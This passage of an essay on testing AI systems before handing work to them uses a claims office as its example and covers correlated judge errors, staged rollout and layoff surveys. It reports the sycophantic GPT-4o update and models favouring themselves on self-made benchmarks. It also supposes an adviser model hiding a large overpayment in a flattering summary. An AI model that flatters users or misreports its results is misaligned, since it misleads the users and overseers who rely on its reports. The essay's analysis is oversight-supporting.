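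Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are also old by now, but all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

### An older version of the problem

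Software engineers encountered correlated errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output. Some advocates also suggested testing software more cheaply by running two versions on many cases and assuming that the output is correct whenever they agree. An office that pays every claim on which two models agree makes the same assumption.

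In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

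Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases of shared failure, a tenth of the actual number.

The programmers had independently made the same mistakes in reasoning. Each shared fault appeared in versions from both universities, so they hadn't copied from each other. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is either zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

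The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting between versions can be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software whose failure could kill people, no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently. Language models have largely removed the old objection to the method, which was its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have again begun to generate many versions of a program.

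### Changing the judge or adding more

Using a judge from another developer is a sensible default because it costs little and should reduce self-preference, but it doesn't make the judge independent. In the data from Kim and colleagues, a shared developer explained only a few points of the agreement between models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges and found that they shared errors even when they differed in model family, the writing style of their instructions or their random starting point in training. Together, the ten provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

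Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

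The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in about 9% of cases, so an office that automatically pays whenever its judges are unanimous would have to accept such errors.

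A second model may repeat the first one's mistakes even if its design is different. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three fast, low-priced language models. The comparison covers 5,003 judgments, such as whether an essay's grammar deserves a 3 or a 4. For the 84 mistakes on graded criteria like this one about which the decision model Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

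More expensive models from the same three suppliers repeated Jev's errors almost as often. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a two-stage system in which a decision model keeps the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. It cut costs, but when the second stage came from the low-priced group, the system was never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge in that group. Panels of judges were not significantly more accurate than their most accurate member.

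Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Among the cases that several people had marked, Jev made 72 confident mistakes, and the markers had disagreed with each other on 62 of them. The markers may also have followed conventions that were missing from the models' instructions. The claims office can reduce both problems by writing down its conventions and having two experts agree on each answer before it calibrates a judge.

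### Giving the judge something new

Giving the judge different information probably makes its review more independent than using a different model does, though none of these studies tests that directly. A judge that reads only the claims model's summary can't discover that the summary omits the repair invoice. It can find the omission if it also has the original file and the harness's record of which documents the model opened. It can also look up the policy and the payment in the office's own systems. This access helps only if the judge can use it well. The Remote Labor Index judge opened the right files and still passed bad work.

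The judge should decide whether the claim is true before it sees the first model's answer, as human auditors do. Otherwise, a fluent explanation could sway the judge, just as finished code swayed the models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

Of these remedies, only human spot checks can reveal a mistake that all the models share. The sample must include claims the judge approved, since those contain the false passes, and it must be large. If the claims model gets 4% of claims wrong, a random sample of 200 contains only about 8 errors. If the judge caught 6 of them, the 95% interval for the share it catches would run from 41% to 93%. To test the judge on more errors, the office could add wrong decisions already found in its log audits or plant new ones in correct claims, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the model's own.

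### Objections that anyone can check

Second-model review is most useful when someone can verify its findings without trusting the reviewer. If the reviewer reports that the invoice is for $480 but the amount promised in the letter is $840, a clerk can confirm this in seconds, however often the reviewer is wrong about other claims. But the clerk would have to check the whole claim to confirm an approval.

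The office can catch some faults with an ordinary program instead of a model. The program can add up the receipts, compare the account number with the customer's record and reject a second payment for the same suitcase. A model can help write these checks, and once a person has tested them, they run the same way every time. Knight and Leveson could examine a million cases only because a program compared the outputs. But such checks cover only what somebody thought to include, so they would not reveal that the model had misunderstood the customer's story.

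Cost is the strongest argument for using a model to review the rest. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, all 5,003 judgments cost about 6 cents with Jev and between $2 and $20 with the three low-priced language models. Those texts were short, so claim files would cost more. At 50 cents a claim, a model could review a year's 20,000 claims for $10,000. Human review at 15 minutes a claim would take 5,000 hours and cost $300,000. Model review also requires calibration. If experts mark 400 claims each time either model changes, at $6,000 a time, four changes a year would add $24,000, more than twice the cost of the reviews.

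The office can combine the two by having people examine only the claims that the reviewer rejects. Suppose the claims model gets 800 of the 20,000 claims wrong, and the reviewer rejects 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Staff then have 1,440 claims to examine, which takes 360 hours, and 480 of them contain errors. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 58. The reviewer would miss the other 320 wrong claims, which would go out uncorrected. If it caught only one error in five, like the judge in *Catching One in Five*, it would miss 640.

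## Combining the checks and handing over in stages

A reviewing model that misses 320 wrong claims can still be worth its cost if another check catches most of them. The table compares the five checks as the claims office would run them, using the cost estimates from earlier sections.

| Check | Question it answers | Main cost | Time needed | Typical false pass | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
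| Held-out test | Does the system get known cases right? | Preparation and expert answers, about $15,000 for 300 claims | Weeks | The system has seen the answers or can look them up | How customers react |
| Head-to-head trial | Is it as good as the people who do the work now? | Duplicate work and judging, $19,500 for a blind comparison and up to $180,000 for a randomised trial | Weeks if blind, months if randomised | The human workers are weak, or judges reward style | Duties outside the tasks |
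| Pilot deployment | What happens in real use? | Supervision, and errors that reach customers | Months | The cases are easy and the supervisors unusually attentive | Rare disasters and slow loss of skills |
| Log audit | How did the system do the work? | Reviewers' time, $6,000 for 400 cases | Days to weeks | Reviewers rely on the same incomplete file as the system | Work not yet delegated, and events outside the software |
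| Second-model review | Which finished cases look wrong? | Calibration, $6,000 each time either model changes | Hours, after calibration | Both models make the same mistake | Facts missing from the material it receives |

### The usual order and when to change it

The office should normally run the cheap checks first, because if the model fails, it can avoid paying for the others. It can start by auditing old claims to find its staff's error rate and testing the model on closed claims. If the model passes, the office can move on to shadow mode and then a pilot with random assignment. Log audits and second-model review can run alongside the pilot.

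Suppose two equally informative checks cost $1,000 and $10,000, 62% of systems pass the first check whichever one it is, and only those systems take the second. Starting with the cheaper check costs an average of $1,000 + 0.62 × $10,000 = $7,200 per system, while starting with the more expensive one costs $10,620. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends a similar approach to the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models, reserving the more rigorous and costly evaluations for some of them.

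The order should change if a pilot could harm people. A service that wants an AI system to prioritise emergency calls should first run a long period in shadow mode and a blind comparison, even if a small pilot would be quicker and cheaper. For work where errors are minor and reversible, such as sorting internal post, an office can go almost straight to a pilot.

The order of the checks also changes when there are no past cases to test on. An insurer with a new policy for pets abroad, for example, has no closed claims. Its staff can settle the first few hundred claims while the model runs in shadow mode, which gives the insurer a set of test cases and a measure of the staff's error rate.

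### What a second check adds

In the earlier example, a good handover gained $100,000, a bad one lost $200,000, and the system had a 60% chance of being good. A test that 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones passed was worth $38,000. Suppose the principal adds a second check with the same pass rates and hands over the work only if the system passes both.

If the two checks make independent errors, 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of good systems pass both, and so do 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of bad ones. The chance that the system is good and passes both is 0.6 × 0.81 = 48.6%. The chance that it is bad and passes both is 0.4 × 0.04 = 1.6%. The evidence is therefore worth

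0.486 × $100,000 − 0.016 × $200,000 = $45,400

Checks with correlated errors add less. Medical researchers handle this by adding a covariance, which measures how far two results tend to go together. A study of sheep disease, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives the formula for requiring two positive results. Applied here, it is

chance of passing both = (chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second) + covariance

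With a covariance of 0.04 among good systems and 0.10 among bad ones, 85% of good systems and 14% of bad ones pass both checks. The value is then 0.51 × $100,000 − 0.056 × $200,000, or $39,800.

| | One check | Two independent checks | Two correlated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good systems that pass | 90% | 81% | 85% |
| Bad systems that pass | 20% | 4% | 14% |
| Chance that a system is good after passing | 87% | 97% | 90% |
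| Value of the evidence | $38,000 | $45,400 | $39,800 |

The second check adds $7,400 in value if it is independent of the first, but only $1,800 if the two are correlated. When they are correlated, 70% of the bad systems that pass the first check also pass the second, compared with 20% when they are independent. In both cases, a system that fails either check is too unlikely to be good to justify a handover, so the principal can stop after the first failure. The principal then pays for the second check only 62% of the time, and can afford to pay up to about $11,900 for an independent check or $2,900 for a correlated one.

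According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, researchers can justifiably assume that their tests are independent only if the tests rely on different biology, such as an examination of the organs and a genetic test. For the claims office, a second batch of closed claims marked by the same experts reduces the effect of chance but repeats any mistake in how those experts read the policy. Shadow mode with different reviewers, or later appeals from customers, could expose that mistake. The next check should therefore share few errors with the first, even if another check would be cheaper.

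Two checks can both give favourable results and still miss the same fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that standard tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

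None of the pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in that trial whether or not its answers were good for them. The experts' doubts came from a different kind of evidence, so they deserved more weight than they would get from counting two favourable results against one.

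### Widening the share of work

A principal can limit its losses by handing over more work only as results arrive. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a method that releases software to a growing share of users as fast as a set risk limit allows. The limit might be the number of users whose trips the company could lose. The share can also return to zero. The method stops at 50%, and moving to 100% is a separate decision. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes how to size each stage to control the risk of using up a fixed loss budget over the whole release.

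The claims office can use a simpler version. Suppose it accepts at most $40,000 in extra error costs at each stage. Before the first stage, it thinks the model's live error rate could be as high as 12%, compared with 4% for staff. At $2,000 an error, each claim could cost an extra 0.08 × $2,000 = $160, so the first stage can include up to 250 claims.

If the model gets 10 of those wrong, its estimated error rate is 4%, and the upper end of the 95% interval is 7.2%. The extra cost at that upper limit is about $64 a claim, so the second stage can include about 620 claims. If the rate stays at 4%, the third stage can include about 1,300. Each stage takes six or seven weeks, and the model handles 10% of the claims in the first, 25% in the second and 50% in the third. By the end of the third stage, the upper limit is 4.9%, just below the 5% the office can accept.

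Expert review of all these claims would cost about $33,000. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty in the staff's error rate and the extra chance of a false pass from checking the results three times. The office should allow for both before it hands over everything.

People must also be able to take the work back. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions two days after completing the release. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was possible because that version still existed. The claims office would have to fall back on its staff, and a firm that cuts its staff before testing loses this protection. At 20 minutes a claim, 20,000 claims a year take about four full-time employees. If the office has kept only two, about 190 claims a week will go unhandled after it switches the model off.

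The office should name someone who can stop the model without asking permission. It can also return all claims to staff for a day every few months to confirm that they still have the access and practice they need.

### When earlier evidence expires

The office should decide in advance which events make it repeat its checks.

| Event | Evidence in doubt | What to do before continuing |
|---|---|---|
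| New model version | Test results and the second model's calibration | Repeat both, then return to a smaller share of claims |
| New instructions, settings or tools | Results for every step the change affects | Repeat the held-out test with the new setup |
| New kinds of claim, such as after a storm or a policy change | The overall error rate | Have staff handle them until experts have marked a sample |
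| No announced change | Possibly none | Rerun the same few claims regularly |

A new version number is the easiest of these events to notice, but performance can fall without one. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort and added an instruction to keep answers short, and a bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour.

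The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. The changes affected different users at different times, so the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. A customer who tracked only the model's name would have seen no reason to test again.

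Repeating every check after every small change would be too expensive, and regulators have looked for ways to avoid this. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's alert, explains that makers of medical devices with AI can have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise certain changes in advance, so they don't need a new marketing application for each one. In its notice of the guidance, the FDA (2024) recommends that a change control plan describe the changes and how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them.

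The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for suppliers of the most advanced models, combines light tests at set trigger points with a fuller assessment if the results warrant one. The trigger points can depend on time, computing power, user access or what the model can do. Suppliers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, but deciding which ones are is difficult. In a report for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues describe how hard it is to set a threshold for how much an altered model's behaviour must change before it counts as a new model.

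### How far old results carry over to a new version

A new version can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave successive versions of two small open-weight models the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. He counted a question as changed only if the difference in success rate was larger than random variation would explain. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3, which did better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but declined in law.

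The same could happen in the claims office. If an update cuts the model's errors from 800 to 600 a year, the 600 may include 300 claims that the old version would have settled correctly. Staff who have learned which claims to watch would then watch some of the wrong ones.

It is also hard to predict which cases will get worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared possible warning signs across six updates of small open-weight models, including the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's. No single sign worked best for every update. In three examples, they sent the riskiest 10% of tasks back to the old model. Only one example showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points (about three tasks) on a set of 164 programming tasks. The old model also got some tasks wrong that the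 new one would have solved. Larger models may change less erratically, but neither study tested them.

An earlier version's pass is still some evidence that the new version is good. Suppose it gives the principal in the $100,000 example an 80% chance that this is so. Handing over without another test is then worth 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000. Handing over only if the new version passes is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000 − 0.2 × 0.2 × $200,000 = $64,000. Repeating the test is therefore worth $24,000, less than the original $38,000 but far more than its cost. The answer key already exists, so if nobody has used the test claims for tuning, the office pays only $750 to run the model.

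### When an AI adviser helps to produce the evidence

The claims office already uses the model as an adviser, so it may also ask the model to design the test, choose the claims, mark the answers or summarise the results. Each of these steps can make supposedly independent evidence depend on the model's own report.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that had written it judged the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.78 on GPT-4.1's and 1.56 on Gemini's.

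When an unrelated program scored the translations, Claude's advantage on its own test shrank from 0.55 of a rank to 0.09. GPT-4.1's shrank only from 0.29 to 0.24, so independent scoring doesn't always remove the bias. Xu and colleagues found that each model wrote repetitive texts in its own style, which it could translate more easily. The effect may be smaller in English, where models write more varied texts. *Silencer* (2025) also found self-bias in tests written by models and traced it to several causes.

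The choice of real claims can also bias the test, even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose the adviser picks claims with complete files because they make clear test cases. If 8% of all claims lack a document, and the model gets 30% of those and 3% of the others wrong, its true error rate is 5.2%. The test will show about 3%, so the model will pass a 5% limit that it should fail.

A summary can hide a failure even if the test was sound. The adviser might report that 97% of claims were correct "with minor discrepancies" when one of them was a $40,000 overpayment. The manager should get the counts and the largest errors from an ordinary program and read some of the failed cases herself.

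People should therefore set the pass mark, control the random draw, approve the answer key and make the decision. If the managers have a stake in the result, an outside auditor should hold the answer key and the untouched test claims, and do the final count. Another company's model would be a better adviser than the candidate itself, but it can't replace these people because, as the studies of correlated errors show, it may make the same mistakes as the candidate. The adviser can suggest kinds of claim that the testers overlooked, prepare files and draft the sampling program for a person to check. It should be allowed to add cases and objections but not to remove any.

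### The cost of waiting

All these precautions delay the handover, which does harm if the system is already better than the people it would replace. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes 500 possible futures that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled. In one, driverless cars went on sale in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average driver, and saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which saved 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they examined.

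The advantage depends partly on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. A claims model may not improve with use unless somebody studies its errors and changes its instructions. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and she acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached the required level of safety. (RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a company that develops driverless vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.)

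The office can estimate what waiting costs. Suppose the model's true error rate is 3% and the staff's is 4%. Each claim handed over then saves $20 in staff time and an average of $20 in errors. About 5,500 claims stay with staff during the 20-week staged handover, so the delay costs about $220,000, and customers suffer about 55 errors that the model would have avoided.

If the model instead gets 8% wrong, each claim handed over loses $60. Handing over all 7,700 claims in those 20 weeks would lose $462,000, while stopping after the first 250 would lose $15,000, so staging saves $447,000. On these figures, the slow schedule is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad model is above about one in three. In the earlier example, that chance was 13% after the model passed the single test, so an office with evidence that strong should move faster. The case for speed is stronger if the office would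 notice a bad model before the 20 weeks ended.

The calculation leaves out irreversible harm to customers and the loss of experienced staff. The office can reduce both risks without keeping to the slow schedule. It can hand ordinary claims to the model quickly while staff keep approving refusals and large payments, and it can delay job cuts until the slower outcomes are known. The office would give up some of the savings in staff time for a few months, but customers would benefit from the lower error rate immediately.

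## How organisations have actually decided to automate

Many organisations have cut jobs or hiring before they knew how well an AI system did the work. Surveys show roughly how common this is. In most of the public cases, the decision-makers' figures came from their own company or its supplier, and covered volume and cost better than quality.

### What executives report

The best-known figures come from Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries in December 2025. According to the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), only 2% of organisations had made large staff cuts because of AI they had put to use, and nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected AI to raise productivity later. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*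 reports from the same research that 60% had cut staff in anticipation.

Dividing 60% by 2% gives the "thirty times" in the headline, but the 60% includes small cuts and even planned ones, while the 2% counts only large cuts. In a January 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article, Davenport and Srinivasan split the 60% into 39% with small or moderate cuts and 21% with large ones. Large cuts in anticipation of AI were therefore about ten times as common as large cuts based on its use. Another 29% were hiring fewer people than usual, which probably explains the "nearly 90%". *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, which Davenport later wrote with Hoque and Scade, instead applies the 60% to firms that had laid off people or reduced hiring.

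The institute advises companies on getting value from AI, and its partner Scaled Agile sells training. Their release reports that 85% of organisations that formally report AI's value to boards or investors get high value from AI, compared with 15% of those that don't measure or report it. But a company whose project went well has more reason to tell its board, so the figures don't show that measuring AI's value increases it.

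Finance chiefs describe much smaller effects on jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on a survey of 734 American executives, run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks near the end of 2025. Asked which roles AI would replace, 50% answered none, 44% named some and 6% were unsure. Large firms had seen almost no change in employment from AI in 2025 and expected a fall of 0.7% in 2026, while small firms expected slight growth. Baslandze and colleagues estimate a loss of about 502,000 jobs across the economy in 2026, or less than 0.4%, with a 95% interval from 262,000 to 741,000.

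Press accounts made these numbers sound more dramatic. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) describes the 44% as planning job cuts, but a firm that expects AI to replace a role may move the person to other work. The "9x" in the title compares the 502,000 with some 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 502,000 is a net change in employment, which also includes unfilled vacancies.

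The finance chiefs also reported larger productivity gains than their other answers implied. Executives at large firms thought AI had raised output per worker by 2.1% in 2025, and those at small firms put it at 1.7%. But their estimates of AI's effect on revenue and staff numbers implied a gain of about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind real improvements. Another possibility is that the executives overestimated the gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they believed AI had saved them time.

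An even larger survey seems to contradict Davenport and Srinivasan. The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?* reports that more than 90% of 6,000 executives surveyed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, saw no effect of AI on employment at their businesses. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since an executive who froze hiring in the hope of future gains could truthfully answer that AI itself had not yet changed anything. The surveys probably also covered different mixes of companies.

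Executives have also been poor at forecasting their own job cuts. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce staff within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported such a reduction. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in respondents doesn't explain the gap. This time, 39% expect a reduction. If that forecast is too high by the same proportion, the real share will be about 17%.

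Tinkoff and colleagues also found that 37% of respondents said AI had some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. The small group that reported large profits from AI was twice as likely as the rest to have a defined process for measuring AI's effects. As with the boards, these organisations may have succeeded before they began measuring.

### Job cuts and returns

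Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were already piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported staff reductions, and the rates were nearly equal among companies with high returns and those with modest or negative ones. If companies were cutting jobs where AI had proved itself, those with better returns should have cut more often.

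Gartner concludes that layoffs don't create returns and that companies should invest in their people instead. The survey supports only part of that. If 80% of companies cut staff, at nearly equal rates in every group, then most companies with high returns cut staff too. The comparison gives no sign that cutting helped, but it doesn't show that keeping staff would have worked better. It also doesn't show how deep the cuts were. In *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), the Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin describes the cuts as mostly small and made once.

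Few surveys include a direct question about whether anyone tested the system first. Careerminds, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources leaders who had made AI-driven layoffs in the year to February 2026. Hoque and colleagues report that nearly a quarter admitted making the decision without first testing the business case. The rest did not necessarily test the AI system, because a business case can be a spreadsheet that assumes the supplier's success rate is correct.

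The workforce-planning company Orgvue also found, according to HR Tech Edge, that 23% of companies that made layoffs based them on general assumptions about AI rather than specific analysis. These surveys probably understate the problem, since executives look careless if they admit to deciding without analysis.

### How many employers rehired

In two surveys, 32% reported restoring jobs cut because of AI, but the percentages refer to different groups. Robert Half, a recruitment company, surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that 32% of all those managers said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Robert Half describes this as "3 in 10 employers". Orgvue's 32% is a share of only the organisations that had cut jobs expecting AI savings.

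If 400 of 1,000 organisations cut jobs because of AI, Orgvue's figure would mean that 128 of them rehired, or 13% of all the organisations. Robert Half's figure, if it applied to organisations, would mean that 320 rehired, or 80% of those that cut jobs.

| Survey | People surveyed | Result | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, United States | 2,000 hiring managers | 32% restored a role | All managers surveyed |
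| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% restored a role | Employers that had cut jobs |
| Orgvue | Organisations that cut jobs, among others | 32% rehired | Organisations that cut jobs expecting savings |
| Orgvue, published in 2025 | 1,000 business leaders | 55% admitted wrong decisions | Those who had dismissed people because of AI |
| Careerminds | 600 human-resources leaders | 35.6% refilled more than half the roles | Organisations that had made AI-led layoffs |

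The Canadian row follows HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, which describes the figure as a share of employers that had cut jobs, unlike the American result from the same company. A percentage of hiring managers can also differ from a percentage of employers, because several managers may work for one company. A manager who restored one post counts as much as one who restored fifty.

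The 55% in Orgvue's earlier survey is also smaller as a share of all the leaders surveyed. Thubron reports in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI after automation fails* that 39% of the leaders had dismissed people because of AI. If 55% of those admitted mistakes, they make up about 21% of the total.

"Regret" is also a loose word. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* covers the Careerminds survey. HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs* reports that 90% in that survey would handle the restructuring differently, which could include someone who wishes they had given more notice but doesn't want the jobs back. The finding that 32.9% had lost critical skills is harder to dismiss. The companies behind these surveys sell recruitment, workforce planning or help for dismissed workers,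 so they benefit if employers worry about bad layoffs.

The reasons for rehiring are more useful to a principal than the totals. Among the American managers whose organisations had rehired, 40% cited knowledge that AI could not replace, 38% cited more supervision than expected and 35% cited smaller productivity gains. A pilot with normal staffing could have revealed the last two problems before anyone lost a job. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* adds that 38% of the Canadian managers said demand had grown, which can lead a company to rehire even if its AI system works as promised.

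### Two decisions that companies partly or wholly reversed

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this. Its members reported that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised.

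Even if the bank's figure was right, it hardly supported the decision. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, about a week's work for nine full-time staff. The calls would have had to average about 50 minutes each to keep 45 people busy. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but its public explanation left out most of the evidence needed to justify the decision.

Thubron reports that the bank later admitted it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". He also writes that the bot's poor performance led to more calls. The union's account shows that staff were busy, but calls to a bank can rise for many reasons. If the bank had sent a random group of callers straight to a person, it could have measured how many calls the bot saved and how many of its users phoned again.

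In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers rated the assistant as highly as human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that conversations took less than two minutes instead of 11. Klarna produced these figures itself, in partnership with OpenAI, which supplied the technology and also stood to benefit from a success.

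Klarna's averages could not show how much of the improvement came from its assistant, because the company did not publish a randomised comparison on the same kinds of request. The assistant may have handled simpler requests than people did, as would happen if a claims office gave a model the simple claims and left people the rest.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept its AI assistant for routine enquiries, and in late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before. This is evidence against removing people from customer service, but it also suggests that the assistant could do much of the routine work.

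### IBM and Ford

Press lists of companies that regret replacing people with AI often include IBM and Ford, but neither case fits well.

For years IBM has run AskHR, an assistant that answers employees' questions about things like pay and leave. The company reports that AskHR handles 94% of common requests without a person. In May 2025 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred human-resources staff, while IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople. On social media this became a story that IBM had dismissed 8,000 people and then rehired them. The 8,000 figure probably comes from 2023, when Krishna said that AI could replace 30% of 26,000 back-office jobs over five years, or about 7,800.

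Thubron includes IBM because the company announced in February 2026 that it would triple entry-level hiring, including for jobs that people expect AI to do. But IBM said the new jobs would involve judgement, customer contact and supervising AI, so the hiring plan isn't evidence that AskHR had failed.

Before IBM relied heavily on AskHR, it had years of records from real use, which are much better evidence than a supplier's demonstration. But IBM also sells the technology behind the assistant, and the 94% figure measures only whether a request reached a person, so an employee who gave up counts as a success. At Alibaba, ratings fell even in chats the AI finished alone, so a high share of chats finished without a person is weak evidence of good service.

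Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers over three years after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. IBTimes UK notes that not all of them were people Ford had dismissed because of AI. Some came from suppliers, and others were promoted from within Ford. According to Thubron, the tools lacked knowledge that the engineers had never written down. Ford still uses the tools and says they contribute to its quality gains when engineers work alongside them. Ford changed how it used the tools, but there is little sign that it had first used them to replace the engineers.

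### Organisations that tested first

Alibaba had stronger evidence than any of these companies, but decided before it was complete. It gave its AI customer-service agent to all its workers the day after the randomised experiment ended, when some customers still had most of a week to return with the same problem. Managers could follow chat times and ratings each day, but they could not yet have seen the full results. They may also have set the date in advance.

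Alibaba's decision to give the agent to everyone was still less risky than a layoff. The agent handled only about 6% of chats, a person supervised each one, and Alibaba kept its workers. A company can reasonably expand a system like that on incomplete evidence if it keeps measuring the results. But Alibaba would have done better to leave some workers without the agent for a few more weeks, so that it still had a comparison group.

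Salesforce, an American software company, reported a much larger change in September 2025. According to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, it had cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 while AI agents took over half of customer interactions. Support costs had fallen by 17% since early 2025. These figures come from the chief executive of Salesforce, which sells such agents to other businesses.

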